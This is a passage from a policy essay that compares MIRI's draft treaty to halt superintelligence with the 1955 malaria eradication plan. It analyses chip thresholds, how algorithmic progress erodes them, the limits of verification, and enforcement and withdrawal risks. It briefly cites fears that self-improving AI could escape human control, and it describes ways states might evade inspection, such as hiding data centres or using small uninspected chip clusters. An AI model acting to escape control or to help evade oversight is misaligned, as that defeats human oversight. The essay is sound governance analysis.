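In 1955 Candau wanted governments to spray everywhere at once, before mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. Advocates of an AI halt make much the same argument for acting early. Scher and colleagues expect that, with time, chips will spread, governments will build secret facilities and better algorithms will need less computing power. Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

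The argument for a quick AI treaty has the same gap as Candau's, because a short deadline makes a plan more urgent but no more likely to work. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit the political will does not exist.

Spraying also bred the insecticide resistance that eventually made it less effective. Chip controls could also weaken themselves by giving developers a reason to find methods that need fewer chips and excluded countries a reason to build their own factories. Delaying controls wouldn't prevent this, since companies already have commercial reasons to economise on chips, just as farmers had their own reasons to use DDT.

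Advocates of a treaty, like those of malaria eradication, also need to consider what happens if it fails halfway. A failed treaty might leave several governments with secret projects and less trust in one another. Scher said in his talk that a government expecting inspectors in a year might hide a data centre first. Although the draft would give countries only 120 days to register their chips, MIRI expects governments to reach the full agreement in stages, over a period long enough to give anyone who wanted to hide chips plenty of warning.

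The closing window is therefore a good reason to start with steps that would still be useful if the full treaty never came, such as recording where chips are and developing chips that can report securely on their own use. Scher and colleagues think developing these chips would take two to five years. Their staged plan starts with measures of this kind.

People can also tire of repeated warnings. On 4 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic revived the idea of a pause because it feared that AI systems capable of improving themselves might escape human control. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) replied that three years after the 2023 open letter, humans were still around and unemployment was low. This fairly answers anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but it is little evidence about systems more capable than today's.

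### What if controlling chips stops working?

MIRI's draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone could keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

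But better algorithms have been cutting the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, 16 uninspected chips could do more each year.

| Years of further progress | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run at the start | Time on 16 uninspected chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
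| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

After a little over four years, a developer could match the largest permitted run without anyone's approval. That might still be harmless, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban below the level they expected to be dangerous. But in the same period, a developer could also match a run a hundred times larger than the ban allows while staying within the ban.

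They foresaw this problem much better than the malaria planners foresaw mosquitoes that rest outdoors. A technical body would test new models and could lower the limits as algorithms improved. Its director could lower them immediately for thirty days, but the Executive Council would have to agree to keep them lower after that. The malaria programme had no comparable procedure.

However, lower limits are harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 chips is already in that last range, so the technical body could not keep lowering it for long.

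The draft's main answer is to restrict research into better algorithms and chips. If this slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the four years would become about eleven. For the limits to last twenty years, progress would have to slow to about 1.26-fold a year. One discovery could also use up much of the time gained. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress.

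Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and rely on whistleblowers. He and his colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough that inspectors could conceivably monitor them while people do the research. In their 2025 draft, they judged that existing AI systems could not obviously do much of it. AI systems now do considerably more of it, so inspectors would also have to find out what people were using the models for, which Scher expected to be much harder.

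MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its AI governance work also proposes restricting the publication of algorithmic improvements. Miotti describes the danger clearly, but his main answer is that governments should act before it arrives.

### Who would be outside the agreement?

MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. This is its clearest advantage over the 1955 malaria plan, which left out the region where the disease was hardest to stop. If the two countries' agreement held, the remaining countries would have fewer chips and less expertise.

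Those countries would still matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. They therefore want every country to join. Members could make and use AI chips under supervision, while non-members would generally be unable to buy them. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists sanctions, visa bans and, if all else failed, narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities building superintelligence.

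Even these powers, which WHO never had, would work best against weak states. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war the agreement is partly meant to avoid. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for writing the rules but a weaker one for enforcing them.

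The nuclear precedent also looks weaker against the standard the draft must meet. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and is usually considered a success, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that a single comparable failure with superintelligence could be catastrophic. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that some governments might go ahead even if most understood the danger, and concludes that a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement.

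Countries that joined might also resent having so little say, because only the Executive Council could approve amendments and only the United States and China would be sure of a seat on it. The African delegates who complained about the malaria programme had little power to change it, but a country with a chip industry or a strong AI company could leave. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its political status would complicate signing. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that lets nuclear inspectors work there, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

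### What if money or resolve runs out?

WHO's special account for malaria relied on voluntary contributions, mostly from the United States. MIRI's draft would make contributions compulsory, which is an improvement. But only members of the Executive Council would pay, so at first the whole budget would come from two governments, each of which could veto it. Charging every member something, as WHO does for its regular budget, would be safer.

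Inspections would probably cost little compared with the profits companies and governments gave up. The temptation to resume building more powerful AI would therefore be a greater threat to a halt than budget cuts, and it would grow as better algorithms made a breakthrough cheaper. Rosenberg and Foege observe that people lose interest in an epidemic as soon as it seems under control. A successful halt would be even harder to appreciate, because voters would never have seen the disaster it prevented.

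A country could leave MIRI's agreement on twelve months' notice, during which it would have to help ensure that it could not build superintelligence after leaving. That seems reasonable for a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China handing over its chips before it left. Three of the agreements that Scher and colleagues cite ended after a major power withdrew. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. The naval treaty lasted about fourteen years and the other two about thirty, which may be too short for a halt that Scher and colleagues think could last decades.

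A lapse could undo the work quickly, as it did with malaria. Under the draft, factories could keep making AI chips, though the Council could cap production, so a country that broke away might already have everything it needed. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips and factories, which might delay such a country by a decade or more, but decided against it because the chips have so many harmless uses. That choice is sensible only if the monitoring lasts.

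The conditions for ending the halt are also vague. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have a track record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI reliably do what people intend. They leave the details open, much as the Expert Committee on Malaria left open what counted as "adequate" surveillance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a simpler proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, to delay superintelligence until 2040. A fixed date is easier to explain and budget for, but it could arrive before anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely.

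### Where the comparison breaks down

Superintelligence does not yet exist, so a treaty would have nothing to eradicate. Inspectors would not have to search for the equivalent of the last few malaria carriers in remote villages, and a country that joined early would have little to give up beyond its plans. However, inspectors would lack a warning sign like the case counts that Ceylon's malaria managers had. They could measure chips and training runs, but nobody knows how close a given model is to being uncontrollable, and a large disaster might come without a smaller one first.

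Chips are also much easier to control than mosquitoes, which breed in any suitable pool. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI. Scher guesses that about three factories make nearly all of them. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is seriously dangerous, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. AI meets the last two conditions better now than it would after several more years of algorithmic progress. Vermeer suggests governance like that of genetic engineering for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain.

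People can read a draft treaty and start evading it before it takes effect, so evasion could come much faster than resistance to DDT did. But unlike mosquitoes, people can also respond to threats, payments and arguments. Miotti's case depends on this, since he believes no country has an interest in building something that could overpower it. However, governments would have to believe in the danger before they had seen it.

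The most important difference may be the value of partial success. Countries that eliminated malaria benefited even though it persisted elsewhere. But if all but one of the capable countries refrained from building superintelligence, they would gain some time but be no safer once the last one built it. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. An AI treaty that eventually failed could therefore still be worthwhile, provided researchers used the delay to make superintelligence safer.
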